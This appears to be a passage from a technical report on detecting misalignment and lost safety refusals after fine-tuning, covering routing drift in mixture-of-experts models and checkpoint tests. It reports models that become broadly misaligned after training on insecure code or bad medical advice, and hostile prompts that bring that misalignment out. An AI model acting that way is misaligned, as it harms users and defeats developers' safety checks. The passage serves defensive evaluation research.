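In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer can test more specifically whether old behaviour survives in experts that received little training. The developer logs how many tokens each expert receives during training, then computes the share of each test prompt's expert selections that go to experts with few tokens, say less than a tenth of an even share. In OLMoE each token makes 128 selections, eight in each of 16 layers, so this share varies smoothly between prompts. If the new behaviour is weaker on prompts with a high share, the old behaviour probably survives in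 the experts that received little training. If the new behaviour is equally strong on all prompts, it comes from the shared layers. Prompts with a high share also differ from the training data in subject, so the developer needs to fine-tune a model without experts on the same data to measure how much of the difference comes from subject alone.

Routing drift on safety prompts takes very little compute to measure, because it needs only one pass through each model and no generated text. It should be used as a warning that more testing is needed. The SafeDelta result suggests that high drift doesn't prove the model has lost its refusals. The model can also lose them with low drift, because experts can change what they do while the routes stay the same. Drift on safety prompts is easier to interpret alongside top-k overlap and the drift on harmless prompts. If refusals have fallen, the developer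 can force the model to use the old routes to see whether a routing penalty is likely to help.

Developers should also run these tests on checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not yet significantly more misaligned than the secure-code model. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had already learned at least 90% of the coding task by that checkpoint. In both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, that checkpoint came at step 8 of 40, so testing only the finished model would have missed it.

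Early stopping is less reliable than this suggests. A difference too small to be significant may still be real, and they used the same benchmark to choose each checkpoint and to judge it safe, so a developer should confirm the choice on fresh prompts. Hostile prompts also brought out as much misalignment in an early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B as in the finished model. With medical advice, the misalignment on these sentences came early, and no checkpoint avoided it while keeping 90% of the task performance. When the behaviour being taught is close to the behaviour to be avoided, developers have to change the training data.
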